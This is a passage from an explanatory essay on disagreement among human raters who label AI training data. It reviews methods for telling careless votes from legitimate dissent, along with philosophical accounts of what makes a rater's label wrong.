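This makes inattention a poor explanation for most of these splits, though even someone skimming a sentence would notice a slur. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three workers per post, a two-to-one split could still be the result of one person misreading. The dataset also has no information about the workers' backgrounds, so they can't tell whether a worker's threshold is personal or shared within a culture.

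They then trained three classifiers on the data to see whether keeping the minority votes would help.

| What the classifier learned from | Accuracy where workers agreed | Accuracy where workers disagreed | Average confidence when wrong on hate/offensive splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The majority label | 80% | 58% | 0.71 |
| The share of votes for each label | 80% | 58% | 0.65 |
| Each worker's votes separately | 83% | 55% | 0.50 |

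Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that training methods can't repair the labels and that developers should change how they collect them, for example by replacing the two categories with a graded scale of harm. The accuracy figures only weakly support this conclusion, because they treat the majority's label as correct even on contested posts, so a classifier that sided with a thoughtful minority would count as wrong. The third classifier also averaged its predictions for all the workers at the last step, which pooled their views again.

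The classifier trained only on majority labels was much more confident when it misclassified a contested post, because nothing in its training data marked the post as contested. Even if a developer can't tell whether a minority vote was careless, keeping it preserves a warning that the post may be contested.

### Answers without a settled preference

Survey researchers have found since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters do the same and that developers then train models on answers that aren't preferences. They searched two public datasets for people who had judged the same or nearly the same content more than once. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is.

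One person in PRISM scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. In PluriHarms, one person gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17% of people's paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

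Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several causes of inconsistent ratings. A person may have no view of the content, as with the greeting. She may also form a view on the spot, then a different one next time because she notices something else. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Raters may also misunderstand the task or have a real opinion that hasn't yet settled.

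The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the person having no view and 14 to a view formed on the spot. These numbers don't describe ratings in general, because the team selected cases with large differences and classified them by reading the content. In about 80% of the 683 comparable pairs in PRISM, the two scores were less than 15 points apart. The unstable answers didn't come from a few bad raters. In PluriHarms, demographic, psychological and behavioral traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, and inconsistency remained among people who passed attention checks.

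Instability of this size can produce disagreement where none exists. Recall the ten participants who made the same choice again in 68% of comparisons after three days. If each of them has a usual answer and gives it with probability $s$ each time, the chance of giving the same answer twice is

$$s^2 + (1-s)^2$$

which equals 0.68 when $s$ is 0.8. Now suppose that all five raters of the wedding message usually prefer A and each says so 80% of the time. At least two of them will choose B 26% of the time. A developer who sees a three-to-two split would have no way of knowing from that vote that the raters usually agree.

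The opposite problem arises when most raters make the same mistake, like the students who all tended to guess household prices too low. A rater who is right then looks unusual. Keeping dissenting ratings helps here, but a developer who assumes that every difference is a legitimate point of view would miss that the majority is wrong.

### Repeating items

The most direct test for unstable answers is to show a rater some items again and use her earlier answers as the standard. The developer picks a sample of comparisons, waits long enough for the rater to forget them, and shows them again with the two answers in the opposite order. If the order stayed the same, a rater who always clicks the first option would look perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend rewording some prompts without changing their meaning, to find raters whose choices depend on the wording.

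Each rater needs a fair number of repeated items. A rater who gives her usual answer 90% of the time will repeat her choice on 82% of items, and someone tossing a coin will repeat it on 50%. If the developer repeats ten items and requires at least eight matches, about 5% of coin-tossers pass, but 26% of the consistent raters fail. The test is also harder to pass on close comparisons, where a sensible person may change her mind.

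An answer that fails the test can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. They would exclude answers that fail every test of consistency, give intermediate weight to partly consistent ones, and give full weight to those that pass. A developer who applies one cut-off to everyone would discard some weak preferences along with the guesses.

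Filtering raters by consistency also changes the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent answers are therefore more than random noise around the same average, and removing them would make a safety model stricter. The researchers leave open whether it would make the model better.

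Part of this relationship may come from the scale. A person who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 can't contradict herself by much, and someone who drags the slider to the top every time without reading is perfectly consistent. If many of the prompts deserve high scores, consistency will partly measure how readily a person uses the end of the scale. A developer who filters on consistency would keep some careless raters and remove people who make finer distinctions.

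A rater who has misread the instructions can also pass a check that repeats items. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so repeating items will not reveal the difference or show which reading the developer intended. To find out how raters understand the word, someone has to ask them.

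### Asking for reasons and checking them

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked raters to explain their labels and later had them check the explanations. The task was natural language inference, in which a rater reads a text and decides whether a statement is true, false or undecided given that text. The four raters, three computational linguistics students and one of the researchers, labeled 500 items on which earlier raters had disagreed.

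The procedure had two rounds:

1. Each rater labeled every item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. Raters could choose more than one label.
2. At least a month later, each rater saw all the labels and explanations for every item, without names and including her own. She judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still stood by their explanation. So a label that only one person had chosen did not count as an error if that person still stood by their explanation.

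One item paired a text in which a newspaper's price for advertising inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" with the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Reason | The rater's own later judgment | The other raters' judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | Rejected | All three rejected it |
| Undecided (two raters) | The text doesn't give the highest price | Both stood by it | All accepted it |
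| False | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected | Two of three accepted it |

In the last row, whether "false" is a mistake depends on whose judgment is the standard. The other raters considered it a valid reading, but the rater who chose it considered it a mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used that rater's verdict, so only "undecided" remained.

Raters stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 89%. Of the 878 different labels that the items had received, 129 were no longer supported by anyone who had given them. The remaining data still averaged 1.5 labels per item, so the second round removed mistakes without forcing every item to have a single answer. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 when the other raters decided which explanations were valid. As with other filters, some of that rise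 follows automatically from removing labels that people disagreed about.

In these data, the least popular labels were more than twice as likely as the average label to be mistakes, but most of them were not mistakes. The raters later judged about 15% of all their labels to be errors. An earlier project had collected 100 crowdworkers' votes on the same items, and of the 100 labels with the least support from that crowd, 35 were errors. A careful rater had defended each of the other 65 after seeing the alternatives. This is the most direct evidence of what a developer loses by discarding minority votes, although it comes from only four people and from a task with stricter rules than choosing between chatbot answers.

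The other three raters' approval was a better guide to errors. Of the 100 labels whose explanations received the fewest approvals, 47 were errors. Reading a rater's explanation therefore helps others judge her answer, though they still disagreed with her own verdict in about half of these cases.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed the same data to see what predicts an error under each standard. When an error meant departing from the consensus label, the odds of one were nine times higher on ambiguous items. When it meant that the rater later rejected their own answer, the odds were about a third lower. This reversal is striking, even though the ninefold figure is partly circular. The researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels, and items with more disagreement have more departures from the consensus.

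A rater's own verdict is also an imperfect standard. Chew and colleagues found that their four raters disagreed with the consensus at similar rates but differed widely in how often they rejected their own answers. They estimated that a rater one standard deviation below average would reject about 2% of her own answers, and a rater one standard deviation above average would reject about 21%. These figures are rough because the study had only four raters, but they suggest that how many answers a rater rejects in the second round depends on her willingness to admit mistakes as well as on how many she made.

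The opposite can also happen, because raters saw everyone's explanations before judging their own. A rater with an unusual but defensible reading might give it up after seeing that others read the text differently. Chew and colleagues propose testing whether certain pairs of raters consistently approve each other's explanations, after allowing for difficult items and for raters who approve nearly everything. Such pairs would suggest that the raters follow different standards, which a comparison with the consensus can't reveal.

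In preference data, the method would find slips more easily than bad judgment. If Ewa writes that she chose B because it was warmer, her reason fits her choice, and she'll presumably still think so in a month. If she writes that she chose B because it was shorter, when A was the shorter one, she probably clicked the wrong button. From the first reason, a developer can learn that Ewa meant her choice, but not whether warmth should count for more than brevity. The method also takes a lot of time. The four raters needed about 41 hours each, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per item.

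### A separate answer key for each group

Where repeated items or reasons are too expensive, a developer may have to separate dissent from carelessness using the votes and some information about the raters. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, adapted MACE for this purpose. MACE assumes that each item has one true label. NUTMEG assumes one true label for each group of raters, so the probability that rater $j$ from group $g$ gives answer $l$ to item $i$ is

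$$\theta_j\,[l = T_{ig}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jl}$$

Here $T_{ig}$ is the group's true label for the item. As in MACE, $\theta_j$ is the rater's trustworthiness and $\xi_{jl}$ describes her guessing habit. A rater who disagrees with the majority but agrees with her own group keeps a high $\theta$, because the reference standard is what the rest of her group says.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, 80% of them in one group and 20% in the other. They gave each item five votes and varied how many items divided the groups and how often raters guessed. NUTMEG's estimated $\theta$ had an average correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As more items divided the groups, MACE and the other standard methods got worse at recovering the smaller group's answers, while NUTMEG stayed accurate for both groups.

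The simulation followed the model's own assumptions, so real data should be harder. Small groups also need many votes. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items, so copying the larger group's answers would give the smaller group's answer 80% of the time. When the smaller group had 30% of the raters, five votes per item were enough to recover 92% of its answers. When it had 10%, even 15 votes per item were too few. This is partly because, with five votes per item, 59% of items would have no vote from a group that small, and the model has to infer the group's answers to them from other items. When the groups rarely disagreed, the model also overestimated how often they did, because one careless vote can look like a group's opinion if the group has few votes.

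Ivey and colleagues then applied the model to real judgments of politeness and offensiveness, grouping raters by gender, age, race or education. Classifiers trained on the resulting labels predicted how each group would judge the politeness of new texts better than classifiers trained on MACE labels or on the raw votes. For offensiveness, no method did significantly better than the others. The researchers attribute this to people disagreeing about what was offensive, such as encouraging messages that contained vulgar words, in ways that didn't match their demographic groups.

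The main problem, as the result on offensiveness shows, is that somebody has to define the groups. If a developer groups raters by age, but the people who like warm messages are spread across all ages, those people will still be a minority in each group and still look careless. The ten raters with two outlooks would all get high scores only if the developer already knew who held which outlook.

Ivey and colleagues mention that developers could form groups from raters' behavior instead, though they didn't test this. Grouping by behavior would avoid relying on demographic categories, but raters who always click the first option also behave alike, so an algorithm might group them together and estimate a "true" answer for them on every item. To prevent that, the developer would need a separate test for carelessness.

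### Choosing a jury

NUTMEG produces a label for each group but doesn't determine which one to use. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022), the developer makes that choice explicitly. The method starts with a dataset that shows which rater gave each label and which groups the raters belong to. The developer then decides how many seats on a jury go to raters with particular characteristics. A model predicts how each rater would judge a new item. The system repeatedly draws jurors who fit the chosen seats, averages each jury's predicted judgments, and takes the median of those averages. It also displays the predicted votes so that whoever makes the final decision can examine them.

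Suppose a developer sets up a jury of 12 for messages like the wedding reply, with seven raters who tend to prefer short messages and five who tend to prefer warm ones. The model predicts that each juror will follow her usual taste 90% of the time, so on average 57% of the jury favors the short message. If the developer replaces two of the raters who prefer short messages with two who prefer warm ones, 57% favors the warm message. No rater has changed her mind or become more reliable, so the reference standard changed only because the developer chose a different jury.

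Jury learning doesn't separate careless raters from dissenting ones. A rater who guesses can fill a seat on the jury if she has the right characteristics, so the developer still has to identify such raters by other means, such as repeated items. The method also needs information about raters that many datasets lack. Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't try it on HateXplain because the dataset doesn't describe its workers.

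The advantage of assigning jury seats over reliability weighting is that the choice is on record. When a Dawid–Skene model gives David's vote five times the weight of Ana's, the number looks like a measurement of how good he is at the task. A list of jury seats isn't presented as a measure of skill, and anyone who thinks people like Ana should have more seats can see whose decision to question.

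## What it means to call a rater wrong

A developer who discounts Ewa's vote for the warm wedding message assumes that her vote should have matched some standard. Which standard depends on why the developer asked her. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of what raters' judgments are for, and what counts as an error differs among them.

### Three accounts of a rater's job

On the extension account, raters apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. A rater should choose what the designers would choose. If the designers think she chose wrongly, they can overrule her, and Coyne sees no reason why they shouldn't.

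On the evidence account, raters tell designers something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's view, such as whether people find a word offensive. Designers would be irrational to ignore good evidence, so a rater's disagreement gives them a reason to doubt their own answer.

On the authority account, raters decide on behalf of the public. Their decision gives designers a reason to act even if the designers aren't convinced by it. Coyne compares a group of such raters to a "mini-legislature". A single rater doesn't have this authority. The group has to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the designers probably have to agree to be bound by its decision. The group has discretion, but its decision about what is harmful must still be a reasonable view of harm.

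Coyne works out which quality checks suit each account. The table adds what counts as an error and who may correct it. Coyne doesn't list these, but they mostly follow from his definitions.

| Account | A rater's error | Who may correct it | Designers' gold labels | Agreement between raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | Choosing what the designers wouldn't choose | The designers | Suitable | Suitable |
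| Evidence about a fact | Getting the fact wrong | Anyone with better evidence, including another rater | Suitable only if the designers know the fact | Suitable |
| Evidence about a community's views | Misreporting her own view or misjudging other people's | The rater herself, or someone who surveys the community | Unsuitable | Unsuitable if raters report their own views |
| Authority | Voting without considering the question, or on no reasonable reading of it | Nobody merely because they would have voted differently | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |

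Careless raters fail on every account. The accounts differ over raters like Ewa, who read both messages and prefer the warm one.

Coyne's advice against using agreement scores whenever raters are evidence of a community's views seems too broad. Suppose 60% of the public prefers short messages. If a developer asks a representative group which message they would rather send, and everyone answers accurately, two randomly chosen raters will agree only 52% of the time, so low agreement doesn't indicate bad data. But if the developer asks which message most people would prefer, the correct answer is the short one for every rater, including Ewa, and perfect raters would always agree. Coyne allows for raters who are good at detecting a community's views, and an agreement score makes sense for them.

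### Which account fits which score

Agreement with researchers fits the extension account, but it is an imperfect test of whether a rater will choose as they would on new items. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the moral judgments of people and language models and finds that they can give the same answer for different reasons. In one case, people considered whether an excuse was relevant to the duty, while the models responded to the fact that someone had stolen a car. The same could be true of raters and researchers. Ana may choose the short wedding message because she likes brevity, while a researcher chooses it because the warm one offers a dinner that the user never mentioned. They agree on this item but may disagree about a long message that invents nothing.

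The Dawid–Skene model fits Coyne's account of evidence about facts because it assumes one correct answer per item, though he doesn't discuss latent-truth models like this one. The same mathematics can also be used to treat people's answers as evidence about a community whose members share an answer key, as in cultural consensus theory.

Neither score fits the authority account. If raters decide as representatives of the public, giving David's vote five times the weight of Ana's would be like giving some citizens five ballots because they tend to vote with the winning side. Coyne accepts that a developer may have reasons to weight votes by group membership, for example to protect a minority. Those reasons concern fairness and don't depend on a rater's estimated accuracy.

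*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes raters who put compliance with the client above their own judgment because clients may reject their work and refuse to pay. A developer who wants to know what these raters think would instead receive their guesses about what the developer thinks. Munir and colleagues want developers to treat disagreement as information, but some disagreement will be missing from the votes if raters were afraid to express it.

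They also illustrate how hard it is to do without a standard. They describe a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which students "consistently underestimated aggression" and community members marked more posts as aggressive. Calling the students' labels an underestimate treats the community members' labels as correct. That may be reasonable, since people who live there are more likely to recognize a threat, but it relies on the evidence account, with residents as the experts.

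### InstructGPT, Anthropic's project and misattribution

Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension, because OpenAI's researchers tested candidates against their own answers and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But the researchers also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, which doesn't fit this reading because it treats candidates as a source of knowledge the researchers lacked. Coyne calls this a minor case of self-defeat, in which one part of a process works against another.

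Coyne reads the work of Bai and colleagues at Anthropic as a case where raters' judgments serve as evidence. The researchers chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues with the model, and hoped the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less filtering. But they also discussed hard cases with raters on Slack, which Coyne thinks diluted the raters' independent judgment, though perhaps unavoidably.

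The purpose of the Anthropic project was to test training techniques, so it can also be read as requiring only that the raters wanted something and that the researchers could check whether the model learned it. On this reading, the raters' judgments didn't have to be evidence about helpfulness in general.

Unclear instructions cause a related problem, which Coyne calls fragmentation. OpenAI asked raters to ensure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A rater could take this as a request for the company's view, her own view or the public's. Raters who interpret it differently are answering different questions, which Coyne suggests may partly explain why raters so often disagree. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues is consistent with his suggestion, since a short definition alone did not raise agreement.

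Coyne's most serious charge is misattribution, in which a developer publicly describes raters as independent experts or representatives while keeping control over which of their judgments count. If the model later causes harm, the raters can seem to share the blame, although the developer made most of the decisions. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", Rubel, Castro and Pham's term for a similar way of shifting responsibility. He doesn't accuse any particular developer of misattribution.

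Coyne's own classification of jury learning shows how easily the distinction can be blurred. He places it under authority because the method concerns whose judgment should count. But the developer chooses who sits on the jury, and a model predicts the jurors' votes. Unless the developer chooses a representative jury and accepts its verdicts, the method doesn't meet Coyne's conditions for authority.

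### Designers who want to track an outside standard

Coyne considers most combinations of extension and evidence incoherent, because the raters would be aiming at two targets. He makes an exception for nested preferences, where designers want the model to follow something other than their own opinion, such as the community's view of what is harmful. Extending the designers' preferences then means finding out what the community thinks, and Coyne says designers should select raters for their ability to do this rather than for their closeness to the designers.

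This exception could excuse almost any screening test, because designers can always say that their gold labels are their best estimate of the outside standard. Coyne does not give the following test of that claim. Suppose the designers' labels match the community's view on 80% of two-option items. Ewa knows the community well and matches its view on 95%, while Ana has learned to reproduce the designers' labels on 90%. If their errors are independent of the designers', the scores are as follows.

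| Rater | Agreement with the designers | Agreement with the community |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ewa | 77% | 95% |
| Ana | 90% | 74% |

A cut-off of 80% would admit Ana and reject Ewa. The test would select against the quality the designers say they want, and the remaining raters would seldom disagree with incorrect labels.

Designers who keep raters like Ewa have a chance of noticing that their own labels may be wrong. Three such raters would all contradict the designers on 17% of items, compared with about one item in 8,000 if the designers were always right. But this pattern alone can't show who is mistaken, because the three raters may share a taste that the rest of the community doesn't have. The designers need a check that doesn't depend on their own labels, such as a survey of people outside the project or, for a factual question, a measurement.

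Designers can also re-examine the items themselves, as Stiennon and colleagues did before largely siding with their raters about articles' opening sentences. The researchers were still the judges, but they treated the raters' answers as evidence that their own might be wrong. If designers can't name any result that would make them change their gold labels, they aren't using the outside standard and are practicing ordinary extension.

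### Three readings of the "true label"

A rater noise model treats some votes as departures from a true label, which seems to require a view of what makes value judgments true. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) similarly argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that anyone who builds an ethics benchmark, which scores a model against a fixed set of answers, tacitly assumes that there are moral facts and that people can know them. Moral realists accept the first assumption. Some philosophers reject it because they think moral claims express attitudes and can't be true or false, while error theorists reject it because they think all such claims are false.

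LaCroix and Luccioni don't discuss rater models, and their argument applies to these models only in part. A developer can fit the Dawid–Skene model without believing in moral facts, because the formula works the same whatever its hidden categories stand for. But a developer who says that a rater was wrong is committed to there being something the rater was wrong about.

There are at least three ways to understand the true label: as an independent fact, as whatever the researchers approve, or as only a quantity that makes training work better. The differences become clear when researchers change their minds, a case that neither Coyne nor LaCroix and Luccioni work through for rater scores. Suppose that in January the researchers label short messages as better, and Ewa fails a screening test because she prefers warm ones. In June, after reading complaints from users, the researchers decide warm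 messages are better.

If the true label is an independent fact, the researchers' change of mind doesn't affect whether Ewa was right. Perhaps she was right in January and they were wrong, or perhaps they were right then and are wrong now. Either way, they have a reason to re-examine the scores of everyone they rejected. This reading assumes that there is a fact about which message is better, which is easy to accept if one message fails to decline the invitation, but much harder if both decline politely.

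If the true label is what the researchers approve, Ewa was wrong in January and would be right in June, and the researchers made no mistake at either time. This doesn't fit how people usually describe a change of mind. Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, imagines someone who believes on Monday that Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, studies some paintings on Tuesday, and no longer believes it on Wednesday. By then she thinks that her Monday belief was false, but that she did prefer Matisse when she held it. If "Matisse is better" only meant "I prefer Matisse", she would have to say that her Monday belief had been true.

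The same goes for the researchers. If they say in June that their January labels were mistaken, they must have meant more by "better" than "we approve of this now". They could say that the true label is the one they would approve after careful thought. This definition allows for mistakes, but Ewa might then have known their considered view before they did, so their first labels can't settle whether she is reliable.

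If the true label is only a useful quantity, nobody has to decide who was right. The researchers train one model on the January labels and another on the June labels, and keep the better one. This describes much engineering work accurately and suits the stated purpose of the Anthropic project. But to find the better model, they need users, judges or a benchmark, and whoever supplies that test also sets a standard. They can conclude that counting Ewa's votes lowered a score, but not that she judged badly.

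Labels may also go out of date because the world has changed. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) criticize the assumption that labels remain valid forever. Their example is Osama bin Laden, whom they say annotators would have called a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001. They consider both labels valid for their time and propose collecting new labels continuously. In their example, events after the first label gave people new facts to judge, whereas in Ewa's case nothing about the wedding messages changed between January and June.

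### When neither rater is at fault

All three readings leave out the possibility that two people can disagree without either being mistaken, which many people find obvious for matters of taste. Kölbel calls this faultless disagreement. In his example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes the opposite. Both know the paintings well and have thought about the question, and it seems that neither should change her mind.

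A short argument appears to rule this out:

1. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue.
2. If Matisse isn't better, Olivia believes something untrue.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

A two-option latent-truth model has the same conclusion built in, although Kölbel doesn't write about such models. Whenever two raters choose differently, the model must count one of the votes as an error.

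Philosophers have several replies, and each suggests a different way to treat Ana and Ewa. Realists accept the conclusion, but some add that a person can believe something false without having done anything wrong. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends a version in which one side is wrong but both follow the norms for forming beliefs. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* offers moral realists a similar reply. On this view, a developer may have grounds to discount Ewa's vote but not to call her careless. Kölbel finds the position puzzling because it implies that a perfectly competent and fully informed person can reach a false belief by a flawless method.

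A second reply is that Olivia and Felicity don't really disagree, because each is only reporting her own preference. This is convincing if the developer asked raters which message they would rather send, but less so if it asked which message is better, for the reason the Matisse example shows.

Others hold that judgments of taste express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Kölbel argues that this doesn't help, because if such judgments can't contradict each other, there is no disagreement, and if they can, one can restate the argument without the word "true".

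Kölbel's own solution is to change the third step to say that it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true *from one's own perspective*. Olivia and Felicity can then both be right, but either could still be wrong. For example, someone who ranks two actresses by looks after forgetting what one of them looked like has made a mistake by her own standards, and a photograph might correct it.

His principle resembles the rule of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who let raters reject their own labels. It also shows that to score a rater's reliability, the developer has to ask her again or ask for her reasons. Dawid and Skene assume that each item has one true answer, and Ivey and colleagues assume one for each group of raters. If each rater has her own true answer, any single vote can match it, and comparing her votes with other people's can't reveal a mistake.

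Kölbel allows faultless disagreement on some subjects but not others. If one person counts 25 chairs in a room and another counts 24, at least one has miscounted. This restriction is also his answer to the philosopher Huw Price, who argues that people discuss their disagreements, and learn from each other, because they assume that somebody must be wrong. A developer who treated every split vote as a matter of taste would have no reason to investigate and would miss errors that a conversation could correct.

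*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) suggests sorting tasks by whether acting on a label benefits or harms everyone equally, a practical distinction that avoids much of the philosophy. Correcting a misspelled word probably affects everyone equally, but making a chatbot's messages shorter suits some users and annoys others.

The sorting also affects what designers can learn from raters who disagree with them. *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to change its view. So if the researchers and Ewa disagree faultlessly about warm messages, her vote doesn't oblige them to doubt their taste. On Coyne's account, her vote can still be evidence that some users will want a different message, but not evidence about which message is better.

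### More than one correct label

Aroyo and Welty reject the assumption that each item has one correct label, even for tasks that look factual. They asked annotators which relation a medical sentence expresses between two terms. One sentence reports signs of a disease in patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents, a type of drug. Some annotators said the drug causes the disease, and others called the disease a side effect. Aroyo and Welty found both readings reasonable, and even experts couldn't consistently tell which relation a sentence expressed.

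Expert labels weren't clearly better in other respects. Over all the relations, the crowd's accuracy was 0.81 and the experts' was 0.79. Experts sometimes marked a causal relation that they knew to be real but that the sentence didn't state, so their medical knowledge led them to the wrong label. The crowd read the sentences more literally.

In place of one label, Aroyo and Welty keep a count of the votes for each answer. If $v_r$ is the number of votes for answer $r$, the score of that answer is

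$$\frac{v_r}{\sqrt{\sum_s v_s^2}}$$

where the sum runs over all the answers. For the wedding message, three votes against two give scores of 0.83 and 0.55. The scores can add up to more than 1, which makes sense for a sentence that expresses several relations at once. For a choice between two messages, the plain shares of 60% and 40% are easier to interpret.

Even this method labels workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. Aroyo and Welty first remove the least clear sentences, so that workers aren't penalized for getting an ambiguous batch, and report that their measures identify poor workers with more than 90% effectiveness. These precautions are sensible for medical sentences, but with preferences, a careful rater whose taste nobody else in the pool shares would look like a spammer.

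Aroyo and Welty's broader theory, that truth outside mathematics is relative and closely tied to consensus, has a similar weakness. The students who all tended to guess household prices too low were wrong, however well they agreed. One can accept that the gadolinium sentence has two good readings and still think a crowd can be mistaken.

Annotators seem willing to recognize each other's answers as legitimate. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, annotators sorted their disagreements into errors, subjective differences, and "orthogonal" answers that were correct at the same time. At first, their answers matched exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted orthogonal answers as compatible, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and in these the annotators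 still accepted that the others had understood the comment and the rules. This doesn't prove that nobody was wrong, since a person can respect a reading and still think it false. But counting every mismatch as an error would make these annotators look less reliable than they considered one another.

### Setting a house standard

A developer can reply that it never claimed to know the truth about wedding messages and only wants its chatbot to follow a house style. Coyne largely agrees. He thinks companies have a legitimate interest in how their models talk to users, and he recommends extension for questions of style. Extension also keeps responsibility with the company.

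Röttger and colleagues add that a written guideline makes the chosen view visible, so people can examine and challenge it. This works only if people can read the guideline. The same researchers mention that Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators became public in 2021 because a whistleblower shared them.

Anthropic presents the published constitution for its Claude models as a house standard. It calls the document the "final authority on our vision for Claude", which is a claim about the company's intentions and not about what is right for everyone. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company also writes that by "good values" it doesn't mean a fixed set of "correct" ones. To be fully open, the company would also have to disclose how it turns this vision into labels and what happens to raters who disagree, since outsiders need that information to interpret a rater's score.

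A company's labeling standard can define what the company wants, but it can't make a false statement true. Aroyo and Welty describe guidelines that told annotators to treat geographic relations as permanent. In one sentence, Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere "to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". Under the guidelines, the correct label placed her in the capital. An annotator who marked her as being elsewhere would have understood the sentence correctly but broken the guidelines.

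For this reason Coyne wants developers to divide the work. Raters' judgments about a medication dose would count as evidence about a fact, and their judgments about offensive words from popular songs as evidence about community standards. A representative group would decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, because Coyne thinks the public should make that choice even though there is a fact about who won. The company would keep its own standard for tone. When an answer is accurate but cold, someone still has to decide how much accuracy should count against warmth, and Coyne acknowledges that developers must ask again whether the designers, the evidence or the public should settle this.
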